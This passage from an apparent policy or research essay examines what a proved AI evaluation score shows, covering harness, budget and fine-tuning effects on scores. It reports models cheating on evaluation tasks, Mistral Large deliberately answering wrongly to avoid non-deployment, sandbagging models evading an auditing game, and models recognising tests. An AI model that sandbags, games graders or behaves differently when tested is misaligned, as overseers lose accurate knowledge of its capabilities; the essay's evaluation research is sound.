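A proof rules out invented outputs and swapped weights. Memorised answers, exploits, lucky runs and unrealistic tasks still produce correct calculations, so a proof of the score alone certifies those calculations too. What else a verifier could learn depends on what the developer commits to, when it commits, and what it publishes.

Contamination is the easiest to rule out, if somebody writes the tasks after the developer commits to the weights. The model may still have trained on very similar tasks, and if the setup includes web search, it could look up answers during the test. A public setup would at least show that the model had access to search. The commitment date doesn't help rule out contamination for a test that has been online for years.

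Reviewers can detect cheating only by looking at what the model did. METR's three figures come from grading the same runs under different rules, and a developer could prove a score under any of them. If the developer publishes only the score, a flag copied from the grading program counts the same as a flag from the target. If it publishes the proved outputs, outsiders know they are genuine and can review them much as METR's reviewers do. If the outputs are too dangerous to publish, the developer might show them only to a trusted auditor. Inspecting the grading code in advance also helps, but it won't catch everything. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, changing or dropping some because they had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to cheat in the revised set.

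Hidden selection needs a different remedy, because a developer that runs the evaluation 20 times gets 20 valid proofs and can publish whichever it likes. The verifier can prevent this by supplying the random numbers for sampling after the developer has committed to the weights and the setup, so that only one run fits the statement. The commitment must come first, because a developer that could still change even one word of the prompt would get a new draw with each change. The developer could still test thousands of setups in private before committing to one, and the proof would reveal nothing about the others.

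No proof can show that the tasks resemble the real harm. Experts have to judge that by reading the tasks, which they can't do if the developer hides them behind a commitment.

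## How much prompts, tools and computing budget raise a score

A lower bound is more useful if we know how far above it the model can score. Researchers have measured parts of the elicitation gap by running the same weights under different setups, and the differences in score range from less than one percentage point to 95.

### Instructions and tools

A model can fail a task because the instructions leave out something the grader checks. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. In more than half of those 28, the instructions and the grading program disagreed. One grader rejected any solution that changed even a single byte of a database file, a rule missing from the original instructions. On five tasks, success rates rose from at most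 15% to over 50% after repairs, because the old graders had been rejecting valid solutions. Repairing a grader changes the test rather than the elicitation setup, but a proof of a score on the old tasks would have certified those valid solutions as failures. Worked examples in the prompt can also raise a score. Schnabl and colleagues attributed a gain of about eight points for Llama-3.1-8B to five such examples.

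Tools matter more when the model has to act. Google's Big Sleep is a language model with a code browser and a debugger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write in *Position* that it was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown weakness in software.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested how well 18 models could attack a computer network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points. Booz Allen then put it in an attack harness, or scaffold, which connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task. The technology news site TNW reported in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* that the model then rivalled the leader, Mythos, which had scored 80. Booz Allen is a contractor that sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious, and an independent repeat would be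 useful. But the test measured a dangerous capability directly, which most of the cleaner comparisons don't do.

### Memory

An agent that takes hundreds of actions has to remember what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Models are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, published results on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

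The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. ARC Prize ran both at every reasoning effort:

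| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

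The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% is slightly confounded because the two best scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the harness raised the score by 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter even beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper, so an evaluator can't assume that a more expensive setup is more thorough.

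*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) examines why memory matters so much in these games. It reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large. TNW notes that any developer who pays for OpenAI's service can use the same features, so an attacker presumably could too.

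A puzzle game is only indirect evidence about break-ins or weapons. ARC Prize describes its games as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, a description that hardly fits a company's network. The size of the gap also depends on how poorly the weaker harness handles memory, and many cyber evaluators already use a better one. But the mechanism should apply to cyberattacks too, because an agent that forgets after each command why its last attack failed will probably be bad at breaking into a network.

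### More tokens per attempt

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a break-in fails the task, even if it could have finished with more. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reported the effect of larger budgets in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They gave models released up to November 2025 far larger budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

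AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at around 660 million tokens, which would cost less than $800 per attempt even at the price of AISI's most expensive run. The curve may well flatten before then. But an attacker who needs only one success may be able to spend more per attempt than an evaluator, who has to pay for many tasks and several repeats.

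AISI later tested more models in more subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, and all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

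An evaluator can have an honest reason to keep the budget low. AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold "artificially" lower success rates. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped scores are useful for comparing models, but a developer could prove that its model got a capped score and present this as evidence that the model is weak.

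Outside cybersecurity, the gains varied a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budgets with their own, averaging over six models:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
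| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming evaluators already allowed a large budget, so increasing it further could raise scores less. On HealthBench, the models' scores had already levelled off within a small budget. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

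Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can test its work and recover from mistakes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with BOTS v1, a defensive test of searching security logs. On Cybench, a larger budget gave agents more time to explore and correct errors, and their success rates rose. On BOTS v1, agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the crucial detail, and their scores did not meaningfully improve. If this difference holds more widely, tests with tight budgets will understate a model's skill at attack more than its skill at defence.

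A time limit can have the same effect as a token limit. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in a basic one called Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to five. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. Gains from different mechanisms therefore overlap, and adding the gain from a better harness to the gain from a larger budget would count part of the improvement twice.

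### More attempts, and more models

The earlier example of ten retries is one case of a general formula. With a chance *p* of success on each of *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p* = 5%, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* = 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could therefore prove a success rate of 5% for a model that breaks in most of the time when given 20 attempts.

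The formula assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Its average is also 5%, but more attempts won't raise its score. Most tests probably fall between these extremes, so an evaluator needs results for each task as well as the average.

The formula also applies only if somebody can recognise a success. That is usually easy in a break-in, but someone with 20 AI-written laboratory procedures, one of which is right, might need weeks to test each. If they have the time and materials to test only one, picked at random, their chance of success is back to 5%.

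McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answers are right. They let models submit multiple answers to Humanity's Last Exam within a single run. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. Even the smaller figure counts a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. On most of the tests, scoring only the first or last answer gave lower results. On HealthBench in particular, models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

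Allowing more attempts can raise a score substantially. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Running more attempts on a fixed budget leaves fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, using ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. Below about 5 million total tokens, one long attempt did better on Terminal-Bench because the short ones ended too early.

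The attempts can also come from different models. If two models each solve 38% of the tasks and their failures are unrelated, between them they solve 1 − 0.62², or about 62%. If they fail on the same tasks, the second model adds nothing. Models can also split a single task, with one planning the attack and another writing the code, for example. A proof about one model run alone gives no information about such a team.

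### When outsiders repeated the developers' tests

In early 2025 Anthropic reported scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks created by METR. The model informally known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. But METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The two organisations' setups produced scores for that model that differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

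Meta had concluded from its own cyber tests that its model lacked dangerous capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores had not been good evidence of that.

These models are now old, so the episodes are better evidence of how badly an evaluator can go wrong than of how large the gap is today. The same is true of a 2023 estimate in which Davidson and co-authors expressed improvements made after training as equivalent increases in training compute. Goemans and colleagues cite the Davidson team's finding that specialised data sets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That figure doesn't cleanly measure what better prompts or tools can do, because a developer can also use such data for fine-tuning.

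### From one model to the next

The gap changes from model to model, and its parts do not all change in the same direction, so it cannot be measured once and added to every later score.

Some of these gains are smaller for newer models. On all five tests where McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones, newer models tended to gain less from using ten. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On two of the tests, newer models also gained less from repeated submissions, apparently because they were more often right the first time. These trends are tentative because they come from only six models.

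The gain from a larger token budget has been growing. Older models lost track of long tasks, so extra tokens helped little. AISI dates the change to around November 2025. For models from the past year, it finds that progress in cyber time horizons looks about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A margin based on a 2024 model would therefore have been too small for these newer models. Goemans and colleagues expect basic scaffolds to become less useful as models improve, and complex systems of agents and tools to become more useful.

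A model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points on that test, whatever the evaluator tries. A shrinking gap may therefore only mean that the test has become too easy, and a harder test could widen it again.

### How a proved score ages

A proof made today will still be valid in five years, and the committed weights will not have changed, but other people will have found better ways to use them. In the notation used earlier, *s*(*M*, *e*) stays fixed while a typical attacker can do more with the same budget *B*. A scaffold that takes a team of experts months to develop may be beyond an amateur's budget until somebody publishes it and the amateur can download it. Falling token prices have the same effect.

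Goemans and colleagues make this point by comparing scaffolds with models. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, but a good scaffold often takes few to design, and the design spreads freely once it is known. Their example is a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

A score can become outdated within weeks. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed the model at 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score at the time. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA announced that the same model had reached 100% inside NVIDIA's own agent system. NVIDIA was promoting its own work, and its result seems to come from the public games, which would make the comparison inexact. Even so, a proof of the 30% score would have been a poor guide to what people could do with Opus 5 by the end of the summer.

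Goemans and colleagues argue that better scaffolds and larger budgets let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the underlying model still limits the highest level any scaffold can reach. They accept that many of the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. They suggest that developers keep testing released models as new techniques appear, and that evaluators ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given time.

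A commitment to the weights makes such retesting easier to check. The developer can run the same committed model with a newly published scaffold and prove the new score, and anyone can confirm that the weights are unchanged. But only the developer has the weights, so an outsider with a better scaffold cannot prove the resulting score without the developer's help.

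## What fine-tuning reveals, and capabilities a test fails to show

Better prompts, tools and budgets don't change a model's weights. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, which can raise its score from zero to above that of human experts. A model may also score low because it has a skill but fails to show it when tested, which is more worrying than a poor setup.

### Refusals, habits and knowledge

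Fine-tuning can raise a score by stopping the model from refusing, by teaching it the format of the task and better working habits, or by giving it knowledge it lacked.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025, showed how much refusals can lower a score. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but scored higher than the experts after fine-tuning. Anyone who downloaded the model could have fine-tuned it to stop refusing.

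Bad working habits are a less obvious cause of failure. Wallace and colleagues watched gpt-oss waste time on slow commands, misuse its tools and give up too early on promising attacks. A single good example can sometimes improve such habits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.1-8B on one correct answer to a reasoning question raised its score on similar questions by ten points. Fine-tuning it on one programming answer instead raised that score by the same amount. Code doesn't contain the answers to reasoning questions, so the training had probably changed how the model approached them.

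Adding knowledge usually takes much more data, but on a narrow test even one example can contain the answer. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on one successful game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models then succeeded nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves.

### Where elicitation ends

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets. It possesses the capability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

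The same idea applies to fine-tuning. Ten examples of how to submit a flag teach a model almost no hacking skill, while a large collection of expert laboratory notes may teach it a lot of biology. There is no sharp line between these extremes.

For a risk assessment, what an attacker could achieve within a given budget matters more than whether training revealed a skill or taught it, because the harm to victims is the same either way. A customer who can use a model but not train it can reach at most *C*(*M*, *B*), the best score with any setup within the budget. A thief with the weights can spend part of *B* on training, so the thief's best score is at least as high and may be much higher.

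The attacker's budget still needs a limit, because an attacker with enough money could train an equally good model from scratch, and the stolen weights would add nothing to the danger. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagine an attacker who can collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but who couldn't independently build a model like gpt-oss.

### Recovering a skill that researchers had hidden

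It is hard to judge an elicitation method without knowing what the model can do. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training password-locked models, with about 7 billion parameters, to do well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

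On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Quality also mattered, since training on a weaker model's answers left scores below those the model reached with the password, however many answers the researchers used.

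They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers and so needs no demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in finding faults in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model at first gave too few correct answers to reward. Evaluators could face the same difficulty with a frontier model whose hidden skill exceeded that of any human who could write demonstrations.

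These models may also have been unusually easy to unlock. In a smaller experiment, models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and co-authors, 2025) compared a wider range of methods. It tested them on password-locked models and on tougher circuit-broken models, whose training disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden skill. According to Taylor and colleagues, the study's results confirmed that a few demonstrations can unlock password-locked models. Training models not to refuse also recovered hidden skills. Taylor and colleagues couldn't repeat that result with their own models, and note that earlier researchers had often used training material much closer to the test.

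### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the attacker they had imagined could make gpt-oss, so they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For biology, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, though gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

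The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions. Its score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, both it and o3 scored zero unless they received hints. Removing refusals and adding the browser had produced most of the gains in biology, but the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped in only 4% of cases. Training on a stronger model's successful attacks, or letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next commands, added at most four points.

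Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. This comparison put gpt-oss below High even after hostile training, and OpenAI considered it when deciding to release the model.

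This is much better evidence than the score of the released model, but it's still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have fallen short, including small training datasets, simple scaffolds, and the possibility that an attacker could add back dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison also depends on OpenAI having measured o3 correctly. OpenAI was judging its own model, which it wanted to release, so it would help if outsiders repeated the work, which they can do because the weights are public.

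### Sandbagging

Fine-tuning can also recover a skill from a model that is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for underperformance initiated by either the developer or the AI system. A developer could cause a similar problem by accident, since training meant to erase dangerous knowledge may only hide it.

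Tice and colleagues found a case of a model sandbagging without being told to. They told Mistral Large, an open model, to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but let it come across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved only two-thirds. In its reasoning for one problem, it wrote that it would give a wrong answer to stay under the limit. Other researchers had already seen this behavior in three closed frontier models in a similar setting. These situations are contrived, because the researchers placed the motive and the threshold where the model would find them. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

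### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether auditors could catch a sandbagging model by setting up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared some models that underperformed on at least one test and others that were harmless. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of them.

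The teams used ten models, five in a practice game and five harder ones in the final. In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, somewhat suspected the other, and accused none of the harmless models.

In the final, the blue team classified only one of five models correctly, which is worse than guessing, even though it had the weights and spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It suspected all three harmless models. One of these was a copy of the small Llama model that the team was using as an honest reference, padded to look larger, and the team had expected a larger model to do better. The only model it would have deployed was Cedar, a sandbagger whose mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Detectors for signs of deception in the models' internal activity flagged Cedar, but they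 also reacted to harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives, and the team didn't trust them.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained Cedar on single correct demonstrations from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores jumped, so the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team ran out of time and classified two of the five models correctly.

Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would also have exposed Oak, which hid only its hacking skill. This training raised Oak's score on a set of hacking tasks by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. So the training probably improved Oak's working habits as well as removing the sandbagging.

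The demonstrations had to match the test. Training Oak on reasoning questions or programming did not raise its hacking score. Harmless models also improved, in one case by ten points on difficult science questions, so a large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it.

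They are cautious about generalizing this result. With ten models and one blue team, they can't estimate how often each method would work. Both sandbaggers in the final came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might do well during training and keep hiding its skill elsewhere. It might also avoid making good attempts, so that reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. On the other hand, the red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither model had to work out when to do so. A model that had to reason about this in writing would be easier to catch.

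A developer testing the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to supply the demonstrations, so it would have to pay experts to write them. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for open-ended research tasks.

### Noise and changes inside the model

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's weights and run the test again. Such damage should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the skill. They do this at 100 strengths of noise with five sets of random numbers, and calculate an improvement ratio:

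φ = *m* / *b*

Here *b* is the score of the undamaged model and *m* is the best score with noise. The ratio ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 when the prompt told models to underperform, but was never above 1.15 when the prompt told them to do well. Two damaged versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 mathematics problems.

Part of this contrast comes from the formula. A model that already scores 93% can't have a ratio above 1/0.93, or about 1.08, whereas a model that scores 10% has plenty of room to improve. The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not, a difference too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

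Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried a more targeted approach in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026). Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Niyigaba and colleagues measured which heads' activity varied together when a model answered honestly and when it was sandbagging. In all four models they studied, sandbagging weakened the links within groups of heads. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 points.

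They then used correct demonstrations to learn small adjustments to those heads. This raised Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 71% on general-knowledge questions that a prompt had told it to get wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 68% and noise 33%. The lead over fine-tuning is small compared with the variation between fine-tuning runs.

The results were less even when the sandbagging came from training. Niyigaba and colleagues tested the two kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions (the "instruct" version):

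| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

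Noise failed on all four models, and fine-tuning did well on only one. The fine-tuning result seems to conflict with the earlier success of single demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations may explain it. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and mention sets of four and sixteen demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for such questions. On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked about as well as, or better than, any method that changed the model's internals. But the same prompt did badly on the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who doesn't know how a skill is hidden should try several methods and keep the highest score.

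### Recognising a test

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

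Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors.

These figures may not carry over exactly to a developer's own traffic, because the real transcripts came from public sources. The transcripts' style also affected the results, as every model found those written by Claude models less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, if the models answered honestly.

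Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests of its behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare in its test environments. Both results are lower limits because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that these rates may be unreliable.

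Signs inside a model can show that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Most of the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test concerns how safely they act, not how skilled they appear. Recognition can even raise a score, if a model uses its knowledge of the test to cheat. So far, there is little evidence that frontier models hide dangerous skills in ordinary tests. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so it would be unwise to rely on their failing to do so.

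### A valid proof of a misleading score

A published, fixed setup makes sandbagging easier. The prompts, tools and tasks are the same every time, so a model only has to recognise this one test, rather than distinguish tests from real use in general. A dishonest developer who has seen the tasks in advance could also fit a model to them. In both cases, the proof of the low score would still be valid.

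The verifier also has less to work with than the blue team, which had the weights and 160 hours and still recommended a sandbagger. A verifier may receive only a score and a proof. Seeing the proved outputs would help if the model made strange mistakes or discussed its plan to fail, but Cedar did neither.

The developer could fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, commit to the new weights and prove the new score. That score would be a more informative lower bound on what a thief could achieve. But without a proof of the training run, outsiders couldn't tell whether the new weights came from the original model. The developer could also keep the new score low by choosing poor demonstrations or stopping the training early.

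## What can be inferred from a proved score

### Above and below the threshold

If the developer whose safety framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50% proves that its model solved 116 of 200 cyber tasks, or 58%, the model has crossed the threshold. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 52%, so some luck in the choice of tasks would not change this conclusion. The verifier does not need to estimate the elicitation gap, because a better setup could only raise the score. The conclusion would be wrong only if the score were not a valid lower bound, for example because the model had copied flags from the grading program.

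If the developer instead proves 76 of 200 (38%), as in the earlier example, the result doesn't settle whether the model's true score is below 50%. Anyone who concludes that it is below 50% is assuming that the gap between the proved score and the true score is smaller than 12 points.

A proved score of 58% would show that the model has the dangerous capability, but it would also oblige the developer to pay for safeguards, so the developer has little reason to prove it. If proofs are voluntary, developers will probably publish mostly low scores, which show much less because the model may be capable of scoring higher.

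### A belief about the gap

The verifier can at least state the missing belief openly, as a set of probabilities. The ones in this table are invented to show the reasoning:

| Gap (points) | Probability | Elicited capability if the score is 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 68% |

Only the last two rows reach the threshold, so the chance that the elicited capability is at least 50% is 0.15 + 0.10, or 25%. A verifier who used only the average gap of 10 points would put the model at 48% and miss this risk. Whether 25% is too high depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as adding needless safeguards, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance exceeds 10%.

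The calculation treats 38% as exact. If the threshold applies to all tasks of this kind and not just these 200, accounting for sampling error raises the chance to about 32%. Most of the increase comes from the middle row, because a model that really solves 40% of such tasks needs a gap of only 10 points.

Real probabilities would have to come from experience with similar models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may be able to use past assessments to estimate the gains from better elicitation when a model is a small improvement on an earlier one, but that a larger jump requires new experiments. The gap is also likely to be larger if the developer committed to the released version, which may refuse dangerous requests, than if it committed to one without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely reported tests of both versions, and that their labels could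 be unreliable. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", yet the model still refused some requests.

The developer's incentives can matter even more. Suppose it tried three setups, each with a gap drawn independently from the table, and published only the lowest score. The chance that all three gaps are too small to reach the threshold is 0.75³, or 42%, so the published setup has a 58% chance of having a large enough gap. With ten setups, that chance would be 94%. A developer that wanted a high score would instead publish the highest of the three scores, and the chance would be only 0.25³, or less than 2%, even though the proof and the published score are the same in each case.

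These figures assume that the verifier had no earlier view of how capable the model was and that the setups are unrelated. In practice, one team's setups probably share weaknesses, which would reduce the effect of choosing among them. But a developer that deliberately looked for a weak setup could find a weaker one than three random draws would give. The original 25% is reasonable only if whoever chose the setup had nothing to gain from a low score.

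### Safety margins

A regulator can set a safety margin by applying the same reasoning in reverse. It decides what chance of missing a dangerous model it can accept, then works out how low the score has to be. With the probabilities in the table, if the score is below 30%, there is at most a 10% chance that the elicited capability is 50% or more, because only the 30-point gap would be large enough. A regulator that accepts that risk would set an alarm line at 30%, which gives a 20-point margin. To cover every gap in the table, it would have to set the line at 20%.

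If the developer picks the worst of three setups, the chance that the published setup has the 30-point gap is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The same margin therefore gives much less protection when the developer controls the setup.

Safety margins are already part of industry practice, at least on paper. The Frontier Model Forum describes experts adding them when direct evidence is limited and leaving room for elicitation techniques to improve after the test. A cryptographic proof would make a margin easy to enforce, since anyone could check that the score was under the alarm line, but it would not show that the margin was wide enough. When outside researchers raised the score on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%, the gain was larger than any margin a regulator would likely have chosen.

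### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

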